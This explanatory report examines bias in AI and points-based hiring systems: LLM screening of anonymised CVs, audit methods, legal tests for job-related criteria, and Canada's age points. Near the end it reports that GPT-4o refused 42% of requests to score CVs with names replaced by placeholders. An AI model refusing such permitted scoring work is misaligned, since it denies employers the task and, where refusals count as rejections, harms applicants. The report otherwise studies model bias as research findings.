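Deleting names from applications before a model scores them prevents it from using names to infer group membership, but this works less well when the rest of the application contains the same information. Many public employers already remove names, gender and nationality. Redaction of this kind would have stopped the program at St George's, which inferred race from surname and birthplace.

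Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the classic example. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team in Edinburgh began building it in 2014. The team trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, to rate candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company knew it was unfair to women applying for technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

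The engineers neutralised those terms, but the tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Nobody could guarantee that the engineers had found every such proxy, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, who also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people. They said recruiters had looked at its recommendations, while Amazon said recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

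### Inferring ethnicity and sex without a name

Amazon's tool learned its proxies from the company's own records, but a general-purpose LLM already has such associations from its training text. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) showed this in Singapore in March. The researchers collected 100 real job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a nameless CV for each. Every CV had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that its score had room to rise.

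The researchers then added a section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, and left the education, work experience and skills unchanged. Each version of this section suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or white. One Chinese man speaks Mandarin, leads the hardware team of a robotics club and builds his own computers. One Malay woman speaks Malay, belongs to a dance group and performs at weddings. With five versions for each of the eight combinations, every base CV had 40 variants, for 4,000 in total.

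When Tan and colleagues asked models to infer the candidate's group, the models achieved F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "Malay" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of Malay CVs that it labels "Malay". The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 CVs, 25 from each of four ethnic groups, and a model labels 30 of them "Malay", 24 correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 96% and its F1 is 0.87. Labelling every CV "Malay" would give perfect recall but 25% precision, for an F1 of 0.40. The study averages the F1 scores of all the groups, so a model that gave every CV the same label would score 0.10 for ethnicity.

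To find out which details gave the candidates away, the researchers removed one kind at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the CV | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

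The models could identify ethnicity from an applicant's languages alone. Languages gave no indication of gender, so the models inferred it from the other details. People did about as well, with 32 volunteers scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender once they had all the details.

Applications can still reveal group membership after the languages are deleted. The table does not show how much the other details reveal on their own, because the researchers always removed languages last. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 versions of 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney. Every version listed English as the only language, and only the descriptions of community work, activities and interests differed. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended group (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) in 76% of cases on average. They were always right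 when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the worst model was right 9% of the time and the best 69%.

### Which candidates gained

Tan and colleagues then tested whether the added details changed hiring decisions. Eighteen models compared each variant with its base CV, which had no section for these details, and could declare a tie. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. If the details made no difference, each group would have a win rate of 50%.

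| Jobs in Tan and colleagues | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in mostly male occupations | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| 25 in mostly female occupations | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 50 in balanced occupations | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

CVs with the extra section beat the base CV for all four groups. The section helped Chinese candidates most. Their overall win rate was about 63%, compared with 58% for Indian candidates.

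In the shortlisting test, the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's CVs got the highest score for the job. On average, about 30% of the variants got the top score. Tan and colleagues treat 100% as the ideal because all the variants have the same qualifications. That is too strict for a measure of bias, since a random difference of one point can keep a CV from the top score, whatever the candidate's group.

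The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups is more relevant. It averaged 6.3 percentage points, but this also has to be compared with the gap expected by chance. If each group had 500 CVs, as here, and every CV had an independent 30% chance of a top score, the best and worst groups would differ by almost 6 points on average. The true chance gap is probably smaller, because variants of the same CV tend to get similar scores, but much of the observed gap could be chance.

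The agreement between models is stronger evidence. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of 8 in the head-to-head test and 2.3 in the shortlisting test. Indian candidates did worst in the head-to-head test, and Malay women did worst in the shortlisting test, where men ranked above women in every ethnic group. If the models' rankings were unrelated, they would match this closely less than once in a hundred million experiments. But all the models assessed the same 40 sets of details, so the agreement may be due to something in those details other than ethnicity.

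When the models had to give their reasons in two or three sentences before answering, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the shortlisting test. But the gap grew for only 9 of the 18 models in the first test and 10 in the second, about as many as would be expected by chance, so the claim in the study's abstract that explanations tend to amplify bias is too strong.

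### Whether the details are irrelevant to the job

Tan and colleagues interpret these differences as bias because they assume the added details have nothing to do with the job. That assumption is doubtful for languages. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employee who speaks Mandarin may be useful even if the advertisement does not ask for it.

The sets of activities also differ in how often they include a leadership position. In seven of the ten Chinese sets, the candidate holds a position such as captain, sergeant or club president. The same is true of three of the ten white sets, one of the Indian sets and none of the Malay sets. The groups rank in almost the same order by these counts as by win rate. An employer could reasonably prefer a team captain to an ordinary member, so some of the apparent preference for Chinese candidates may be a preference for leadership.

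The researchers checked for job relevance. They note that Chinese candidates came first in all three types of occupation, but this does not rule out the leadership explanation, because a captaincy may count in any job. Their better check used CVs that differed from the base CV only in a line listing languages, for 98 jobs with no language requirement. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four models tested. With GPT-5 mini, it won 89% of the time, 13 points more than the lowest group, while the gap in the other three models was 1 to 5 points.

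Leadership cannot explain that result, but the usefulness of Mandarin still could. An auditor could test this by giving every candidate an equivalent role, such as captain of the basketball or sepak takraw team, and stating in the advertisement that all work is in English. This test would not show whether an employer may reward a language that the job does not require.

GPT-5 mini's result also shows why a CV without the section is a poor baseline. Adding one line about languages gave every group a win rate of at least 75% against an otherwise identical CV. Chen and Xiao included a more useful control, a section of the same kind with no ethnic cues. When their models had to choose, CVs with this neutral section beat CVs without such a section 65% of the time, compared with 59–63% for CVs whose section suggested a particular group. Most of the advantage therefore came from having the section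 at all.

Other checks by Tan and colleagues make some technical explanations unlikely. CV length barely correlated with results, and removing an instruction to "use the full range" of scores hardly changed the gap between groups in the four models they retested.

The details are also deliberate stereotypes. Few real applicants list Mandarin, the Chinese chess club, Go and Sun Tzu on one CV. The researchers acknowledge this and present their results as a measure of how vulnerable the models are, not of how much discrimination occurs. The study is convincing evidence that models can infer ethnicity from an anonymised CV, but weaker evidence that they penalise applicants for it.

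### Word choice and colleges

A CV written by an LLM can reveal the applicant's gender even after the name is removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several LLMs write CVs from 30 real German job-matching profiles, each under 40 different names. They deleted the names from the CVs and replaced gendered job titles, changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater", for example. A simple statistical model could still tell whether a CV had been written for a man's or a woman's name 83% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing.

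The strongest clue to gender was the word "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a specialist, which the LLMs used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into one term, and Gemini more often used "Profi". Few recruiters would notice this pattern, but a scoring system trained on past decisions could pick it up. Whether a name was Turkish or German had almost no detectable effect on these CVs. An applicant can avoid the problem by leaving their name out of the prompt.

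Colleges are harder to hide because employers usually want to know where a candidate studied. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso et al., 2025) covers college as a signal of group membership.

The researchers gave 12 models 400 pairs of real CVs and job descriptions, replacing the candidate's college with an Ivy League university, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known one. College affected the ratings in more occupations than race or gender did. The share of occupations affected was about 40% for Llama 3.1, compared with 20% for the previous version.

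In the newer Llama, Yi and GPT models, listing a women's college or a historically Black college changed a candidate's rating by at most about 0.03 points on average on a ten-point scale, equivalent to 3 candidates in 100 gaining or losing one point. The effects were larger in the newest Mistral model, reaching 0.19 points in favour of historically Black colleges and 0.10 points against women's colleges in some types of occupation. Because these colleges were compared with Ivy League universities, a lower rating for a women's college could reflect prestige instead of gender. Comparing women's colleges with mixed colleges of similar standing would separate the two.

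*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* includes the women's names Lucía, Juana and Blanca in its list of Mexican men's names, so its finding that gender mattered less is shaky too. The study also did not vary candidates' addresses, so it cannot show whether a postcode affects the rating.

### The wording of the advertisement

When a model scores a CV against a job advertisement, the advertisement may change how much a group signal affects the score. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the advertisement and had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. They described the candidate only by a stated gender or race.

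Women scored 6.72 for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for those with words such as "supportive". Men scored 6.85 and 7.11. The researchers call this a penalty for women, but women scored only 0.13 points below men with the competitive wording and 0.42 points above them with the supportive wording.

Replacing a commitment to diversity with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the average score for Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25 and for white candidates from 7.16 to 6.16. The new wording removed most of Black candidates' advantage but did not, on average, put them behind white candidates. Mistral was an exception and scored non-white candidates lower.

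In another version, the models played jobseekers and rated their own interest in the job. The "cultural fit" wording reduced interest by 1.60 points when the prompt described the jobseeker as Black, 0.68 when it described them as white and 0.73 when it did not mention race. The stated race affected the ratings, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test whether a hobby or college that suggests race has the same effect. An auditor of anonymised applications should at least use the employer's own advertisements, since testing with a neutral one might miss a problem.

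### Auditing a redacted application

These experiments suggest a procedure for auditing anonymised applications. The auditor first tests whether anyone can predict the candidate's group from the redacted file, then finds out which fields make this possible, and finally tests whether those fields change the score.

The auditor needs to know applicants' groups for the first step, as they do when comparing selection rates. They train a model to predict the group from some of the redacted files, test it on the others, and compare its accuracy with a baseline. If 80% of applicants are men, for example, guessing "man" every time is right 80% of the time. An employer with few applicants can ask an LLM to infer the group instead of training a model, as long as the LLM is allowed to answer "cannot determine".

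A test that uses a weak prediction model can underestimate how much anonymised applications still reveal about group membership. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) matched men and women with similar skills and experience from a collection of 709,000 real CVs from eight American IT firms. Given one CV from each sex, a simple word-based model correctly identified the woman's 85% of the time. This fell to 78% without names and contact details, and to 75% without gendered words such as "waitress". Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. But when the researchers gave the same cleaned CVs to a more powerful language model, the figure rose to 82%.

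The second step is to remove fields one at a time, and the order matters. Suppose Nadia's CV lists Armenian among her languages and mentions volunteering at an Armenian Sunday school. An auditor tests whether a model can tell applicants of Armenian descent from an equal number of others with similar CVs:

| Fields left in the file | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Languages and volunteering | 95% |
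| Volunteering only | 93% |
| Languages only | 94% |
| Neither | 52% |

Either field alone is enough to identify the group, so removing only one barely changes the result, and each looks harmless. The auditor should therefore also start from a file with neither field and add each one back separately. The Singapore experiment did this for languages but not for the other details.

The auditor also has to retrain the prediction model after each removal, because a new model may use clues that the old one did not. Parasurama and Sedoc did not do this when they deleted the words that best predicted gender. Deleting 10,000 of them lowered the figure from 82% to 72%, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 54%, but a retrained model might have predicted gender better. Once the figure fell below about 70%, the deletions also made their screening model worse at predicting which applicants employers had called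 back.

### Why predictability does not prove use

The third step is necessary because a scoring system may not use all the information in the file. Suppose the employer uses the points formula for Nadia's payroll job. Her descent can be predicted from her redacted CV with 95% accuracy, but the formula counts only her experience, degree and certificates. If the auditor changes the Armenian Sunday school to a Lutheran one, her score is still 50.

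With an LLM, the auditor has to run the same swap as a paired test. Replacing a detail is better than deleting it, because deleting it also makes the CV shorter and less complete. The Sunday school is easy to replace, but the language has to be swapped for one that is equally useless for the job, such as Icelandic. If the scores change, the auditor still has to check that the two versions differ only in what they suggest about the candidate's group.

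In the clearest real example, Chen and Xiao's models identified every candidate's group when the cues were explicit, yet any shared difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. This limit applies only to an effect common to all the minority groups, so opposite effects on different groups could still cancel out. Their shortlisting test is less informative because most of the models passed every candidate.

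The same study shows how a badly designed test could have led to the opposite conclusion. When the models had to pick one of two CVs, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

A scoring system can be biased even when group membership is hard to predict from the applications. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 50 of the women mention a women's club or college. A model that labels those 50 "women" and everyone else "men" is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. But if the scoring system takes ten points off for the word "women's", which Amazon's tool also penalised, those 50 women may all lose their interviews. The auditor would find this by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" and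 scoring the CVs again.

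## Deciding whether a scoring factor is legitimate

A paired test can show that a factor lowers some candidates' scores, but not whether the employer may use that factor. Penalising the word "women's" is easy to condemn, because belonging to a women's chess club has no bearing on most jobs. The hard cases are factors that predict good work and also track a protected attribute, as fluent German does in Germany. An auditor can examine such a factor with four questions:

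1. Is it related to this particular job?
2. How strong is the evidence that it predicts performance?
3. Does it measure the skill itself or something that usually accompanies the skill?
4. Would another measure work as well and disadvantage fewer people?

### Testing the bonus for a German degree

Nadia's formula gives a bonus for a degree from Germany on the theory that people who studied there know the tax law that payroll work requires. That answers the first question for a payroll job, though it wouldn't for a warehouse job at the same company. Someone still has to check whether the theory is true.

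Suppose the employer has 80 payroll clerks whom it hired before it introduced the bonus. All of them took a short test of payroll law on their first day, and nobody used the results. The employer now counts how many made a serious error in their first year:

| Clerks | Made a serious error |
|---|---|
| German degree | 8 of 40 |
| Other degree | 10 of 40 |
| Passed the payroll-law test | 4 of 40 |
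| Failed the payroll-law test | 14 of 40 |

The difference between the two kinds of degree could easily be due to chance, but a difference as large as the one between the test groups would occur by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred. The degree is therefore a poor stand-in for knowledge that the employer can measure directly, and Nadia could pass the test without having studied in Germany. The employer should replace the bonus with the test, then calculate the test's impact ratio.

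Real validation studies are rarely this simple. An employer that has always required German degrees has no employees without one to compare. Supervisors' ratings may also be biased, so error counts are a better measure in jobs where errors can be counted. Many employers leave validation to the vendor, but Castleman and colleagues cite a review of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments of job candidates, which found that only one had published validation studies.

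### Business necessity and proportionality

American law on this question goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII even without any intent to discriminate. Since 1991 the statute itself has set out three steps:

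1. The candidate shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so people disagree about how much an employer must prove. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion sets a very low standard by presuming that selection procedures are job-related and requiring only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The German-degree bonus would meet this standard without further evidence because its link to tax law is plausible. On a stricter reading, the employer would need evidence like the comparison of the 80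 clerks.

According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies object to this standard and to the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. *Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with such a low standard, since Duke Power could have called its diploma requirement helpful.

Under European law, a criterion must serve a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The British wording is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The important difference from the American test is that a European employer has to address alternatives as part of its own defence, because a criterion is not necessary if a milder one would do. In the United States, the candidate has to identify a better alternative.

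### From "native speaker" to a language test

Luther's *Limitation period for compensation claim on grounds of discrimination* (2018) describes how Germany's Federal Labour Court applied the European test in 2017. A book publisher advertised for temporary office staff with "German as mother tongue" and did not consider a man born in Ukraine who spoke fluent German and had studied at a German university. The publisher argued that the person hired had to help write a book in German. The court found that very good German would be enough for that, and upheld €3,200 in compensation for indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

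Suppose 200 nationals and 100 migrants apply for a similar job. The table compares the native-speaker rule with a language test at two pass marks:

| Requirement | Nationals admitted | Migrants admitted | Impact ratio for migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 190 (95%) | 10 (10%) | 0.11 |
| Test, higher pass mark | 160 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Test, lower pass mark | 180 (90%) | 80 (80%) | 0.89 |

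The higher pass mark lets through at least 50 migrants whom the native-speaker rule would have rejected. At least 30 nationals who are native speakers fail, so the old rule was also admitting people whose German was not good enough. The gap in favour of nationals shrinks from 85 percentage points to 20.

The test removes the part of the disparity unrelated to ability in German, but the employer still has to justify the remaining 20 points by showing that the job requires the level it chose. If clerks who would pass only at the lower mark handle letters and phone calls just as well, the higher mark excludes 20 migrants and 20 nationals for no good reason. If those clerks regularly misread notices from the tax office, the higher mark may be lawful despite a ratio below four-fifths.

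Courts have also examined language requirements for other jobs. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* describes an Austrian case in which a graphic designer needed some German but did not need to be a native speaker. The anti-discrimination organisation BUG reports that in 2010 a Hamburg court ordered a postal company to pay damages to an applicant from the Ivory Coast for indirect ethnic discrimination. The company had required spoken and written German for a job delivering mail. DW reported that the EU's top court annulled a recruitment call for drivers at the European Parliament because applicants had to use English, French or German.

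A native-speaker rule can be unjustified even where mother tongue predicts success. Statistics Canada's *Immigration selection factors and the earnings of economic principal applicants* (2022) compares skilled immigrants who spoke English. In their first two years in Canada, those whose mother tongue was neither English nor French earned 29% less than native English speakers. Some of this gap presumably reflects weaker English, but some may reflect employers' reactions to accents and foreign names. A score based on mother tongue would penalise candidates for those reactions as well as for weaker English.

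Canada avoids this in Express Entry, its system for selecting skilled immigrants, by awarding points for tested English and French. Test results also appear to predict later earnings better than people's own descriptions of their language skills, according to *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry’s Federal High Skilled Programs*, a discussion paper from the country's immigration department, IRCC.

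Asking for a "digital native" can discriminate by age. Orrick's *Looking for a Digital Native in a Job Ad is Discriminatory* (2025) describes a case brought by a German applicant born in 1972. The labour court and the appeal court both treated the term as a sign of age discrimination because it suggests someone who grew up with digital technology. The labour court awarded the applicant €7,500, according to Ius Laboris. An employer that needs someone to run its social media accounts can ask for examples of that work instead.

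### When a control variable hides the disparity

Auditors often compare candidates with similar qualifications, which statisticians call controlling for those qualifications. This can hide a disparity if discrimination helped determine who has those qualifications.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women of equal ability apply for a job. Their previous employers discriminated, promoting 100 of the men to senior posts but only 50 of the women. The scoring system passes 60% of senior candidates and 20% of junior ones, whatever their sex:

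| Previous post | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Junior | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| All candidates | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The system passes 20 fewer women than men, although the groups are equally able, because it carries earlier discrimination into a new decision. An auditor who controls for seniority finds no gap.

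Controlling for every input cannot show whether a rule-based system discriminates indirectly. Under the native-speaker rule, all 190 native-speaking nationals and all 10 native-speaking migrants pass, while everyone else fails. After controlling for mother tongue, the gap between nationals and migrants is zero, even though the impact ratio is 0.11. Controlling for every input removes the gap for any formula that does not use the protected attribute itself, because two candidates with the same inputs always get the same score.

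The opposing view is that a measure of bias is also inaccurate if it ignores real differences in qualifications. Suppose 100 nurses trained locally and 100 trained abroad apply to a hospital, and 80 of the first group and 40 of the second have the licence the law requires. A system that passes the licensed applicants and rejects the rest has an impact ratio of 0.50. Calling the system biased because of that ratio would blame the hospital for a rule it has to follow. The licensing authority may be treating foreign diplomas unfairly, but the hospital cannot correct that by employing unlicensed nurses.

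The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court refused to infer discrimination from that difference alone. It required the plaintiffs to identify the practice that caused it, since disparities can have many innocent causes. Congress later changed other parts of the ruling but kept that requirement, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes.

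Both views can be right because they concern different factors. Controlling for the licence is reasonable because nobody may do the job without one. Controlling for seniority is reasonable only if holding a senior post made people better at the new job, which the employer would have to show. An auditor should therefore report the gap before and after each control, with the evidence that the control is job-related.

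Pay is an especially tempting factor because it predicts well, but it also reflects discrimination. Statistics Canada found that the usual selection factors, including age, education, language and Canadian work experience, explained about 15% of the variation in immigrants' earnings one to two years after arrival. Adding what they had earned in Canada before they became permanent residents raised this to 26%. But if women earn less than men for the same work, points for individual pay would penalise them again.

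Canada compromised by scoring the typical pay of a candidate's occupation, so that everyone in an occupation is treated alike even if men earn more in it. IRCC's *2026 consultations on potential Express Entry reforms* (2026) describes the proposal, and its *Changes to Express Entry for high-wage occupations* (2026) announced the new points, which took effect on 3 November. This removes the effect of unequal pay within an occupation, but not of unequal access to well-paid occupations.

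### The right to work

An employer may usually reject someone who cannot legally do the job, but who gets rejected depends on exactly what the employer asks. Suppose 100 foreign citizens apply for a job in Germany. Sixty already have permission to do it, 25 could get permission before the starting date, and 15 could not. Requiring German citizenship would reject all 100. Requiring current permission would reject 40, and requiring permission by the starting date would reject 15. Only the last requirement matches what the employer needs, unless the employer has a good reason not to wait for a permit or help with the application.

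*Indirect race discrimination a risk if recruitment policies limit applicants* (Charlton, 2009) reports that Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed an appeal by the law firm Osborne Clarke. After that ruling, employers with a blanket ban on candidates from outside the European Economic Area could face claims of indirect race discrimination. Some jobs legally require a particular citizenship, often for security reasons, and in those cases the employer can ask for it openly.

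### Age points in Express Entry

Age is a protected attribute that some governments score openly. Express Entry ranks candidates by their total points and invites those at the top to apply for permanent residence. These are the current points for age, from IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*:

| Age | Points without a partner | Points with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or younger | 0 | 0 |
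| 18 | 99 | 90 |
| 19 | 105 | 95 |
| 20–29 | 110 | 100 |
| 30 | 105 | 95 |
| 35 | 77 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 41 | 39 | 35 |
| 42 | 28 | 25 |
| 43 | 17 | 15 |
| 44 | 6 | 5 |
| 45 or older | 0 | 0 |

Between 30 and 40, a candidate without a partner loses five or six points a year, and then 11 points a year until 44. If Nadia applied alone at 41, she would get 71 fewer points than at 29. That is slightly more than the 68-point gap between intermediate English (level 7 on the Canadian scale) and the highest scored level, and more than twice the 30-point gap between a bachelor's degree and a doctorate.

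The main argument for awarding points for age is that age predicts earnings. *Which immigration selection factors best predict the earnings of economic principal applicants?* (Picot, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a key goal of selection as finding people with the best long-term economic potential. In results summarised by Statistics Canada, immigrants who arrived aged 40 to 44 earned 12% less in the first two years than those who arrived aged 25 to 29, after controlling for other factors. Ten to eleven years after arrival, the difference was 23%. Younger immigrants also have more years left to work and pay taxes. Earlier this year, IRCC was considering keeping the age points because the core factors predict earnings well.

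Christina Clark-Kazak, the best-known critic of age points, argues in an article reposted by HR Law Canada that they stereotype older workers and conflict with hiring practices that forbid asking about age. Clark-Kazak's archival research also suggested that Tom Kent, who designed the original points system, had no clear policy reason for including age. The University of Ottawa describes Clark-Kazak's book on the subject as an appeal to bring immigration policy into line with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

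Clark-Kazak also points out that the system rewards experience while penalising the time it takes to acquire. Under the current table, a single candidate who turns 41 while completing a fourth year of work in Canada gains 8 points for experience and loses 11 for age. Experience abroad earns nothing extra after three years, so a specialist with 15 years gets the same points for it as someone with three. A related complaint, in a commentary on Mondaq, is that Canada is selecting junior workers when it also needs people who can train them.

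Clark-Kazak also argues in Scroll.in that older immigrants will not drain the public pension plans because benefits depend on contributions. This is only a partial answer, because Canada also has a tax-funded old-age pension and the argument does not address the difference in earnings.

The evidence supports giving age some weight, but not this much for everyone. All the selection factors together explained only about 9% of the variation in earnings after ten years, so age is a poor guide to any individual's prospects. Age is also partly a stand-in for foreign work experience. Statistics Canada notes that researchers often use a younger age as a proxy for having less of it, which implies that Canadian employers may be undervaluing that experience. A forecast can be accurate because employers discriminate, as with the "harsh reality" defence of AMAS.

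The age penalty may not apply to everyone. An earlier Canadian study, quoted by Job Market Monitor (2015), found that age had no significant negative effect on earnings among immigrants whose mother tongue was English or French. If newer data confirmed this, a smaller deduction for candidates with excellent test results would fit the evidence better than the same deduction for everyone.

Canada's rules also differ on the age at which candidates start losing points. IRCC's *Federal skilled workers selection criteria*, which help decide who may enter the pool, give full marks for age up to 35. By that age, a candidate without a partner has already lost 30% of the age points in the ranking. The two tables have different purposes, but research on earnings can hardly have determined both.

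### Measuring whether a model selects on merit

An employer that has settled on legitimate factors still has to check that its model uses them. Castleman and colleagues define two measures for this, using their pairs of CVs with a known order of merit:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model picks neither candidate / all equal pairs

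For the equal pairs, the researchers reworded a CV without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender to the two versions. The table gives criterion validity when the candidates differed by one or three qualifications. The ranges cover CVs written by two LLMs. The last column gives discriminant validity for software-engineering jobs.

| Model in Castleman and colleagues | One qualification apart | Three apart | Picks neither of two equals |
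|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The two measures should be read together, because a model that never chose anyone would score 100% on discriminant validity and 0% on criterion validity. Llama 3.3 70B appeared neutral between equally qualified candidates, but it also declined to choose in many pairs where one candidate was better. Gemma 3, by contrast, usually found the better candidate but also picked a winner in most pairs where neither was better.

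When models failed to pick the stronger candidate, they usually chose neither candidate. In the median model, these abstentions made up 93% of errors. A recruiter who reviews undecided pairs can correct these errors, but a system that must rank everyone lacks this safeguard.

The bias that remained mostly disadvantaged white men. When the CVs signalled race and gender explicitly, for example through an award from an association for a particular group, models picked white men in 14% of equal pairs and the other groups in 22–25%. When names were the only signal, the rates were 10–12% for every group. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers have overcorrected for earlier biases. But if the white candidates' awards followed the same template, they came from associations for white professionals, and the models might have been reacting to how unusual those associations are.

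One of their results is probably a mistake. They report that models allowed to abstain favoured white over Black software engineers, the reverse of what they found when models had to choose. For all nine models, the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures, so somebody seems to have copied one set into the wrong table.

Average criterion validity for software jobs was also 9 points lower on more realistic material, anonymised CVs that real people had posted on Reddit. The design gives all qualifications equal importance and defines merit by the job advertisement. High criterion validity therefore cannot show that the advertised requirements are legitimate. If an advertisement demanded a native speaker, a model that always chose native speakers would get a perfect score.

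Before testing names, Roy and colleagues used this method in *Can AI Judge You?* to test how their four models responded to qualifications. For each of the 14 jobs, they started from a CV that met the requirements, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions. Each model assessed each of the 210 CVs 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in total. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the average result fell after the removal of three required qualifications:

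| Model in Roy and colleagues | Yes-or-no decision | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions changed for only two jobs, even though the candidates lacked three qualifications the employer had called essential. MiniMax lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. Asking the models to check qualifications one by one did not reliably solve the problem, because MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing qualifications, compared with 87% for DeepSeek.

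The comparison makes scores look somewhat better than they are, because any fall in the average counts, however small, and chance alone would lower about half of the scores. But chance would rarely lower all 14, so the advantage is real for large differences in qualifications.

The order of the CVs again affected head-to-head comparisons, but here it favored the second CV. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time.

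The researchers also asked people working in the relevant fields whether the changes made a CV better or worse. In about 20% of 186 judgments, the experts disagreed with the intended answer, even though the form highlighted every edit. GPT-5.6 had sorted the qualifications into required and preferred, so some of the "requirements" may not matter much to people who do the work.

The audit also estimated how much each qualification counted. For the software engineer, removing experience with databases lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 19.6 points but DeepSeek's by only 3.9. Removing experience with automated testing raised DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points. An employer with evidence about which skills predict good work can compare that evidence with these estimates and reject a model that weights the skills wrongly.

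## Correcting a score once bias is found

An employer that finds an unjustified disparity can change the scoring system's inputs, how the system computes the score, or what happens to the score afterwards. Changes to the inputs are usually the easiest to make and check.

### Removing a factor

Deleting a factor from a points formula can push the applicants who benefited from it below the cut-off. If Nadia's employer drops the ten-point bonus for a German degree but keeps the cut-off at 60, applicants with her record and a Cologne degree fall to 50 points and fail along with her. Outcomes are then equal, but nobody with that record gets an interview. The employer also has to lower the cut-off or replace the bonus with something better, such as the payroll-law test.

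The candidate's name is the obvious factor to remove when an LLM does the scoring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested this with 60 CVs in Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models rated the CVs from 1 to 10 and scored the versions with women's names 0.16 points higher on average. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of this advantage.

The software replaced every name with a placeholder, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. If an employer's system treated a refusal as a rejection, removing the names would do far more harm than the original bias. Removing names also achieves less when the rest of the CV reveals the candidate's group, as it did in the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues.

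### Telling the model to be fair

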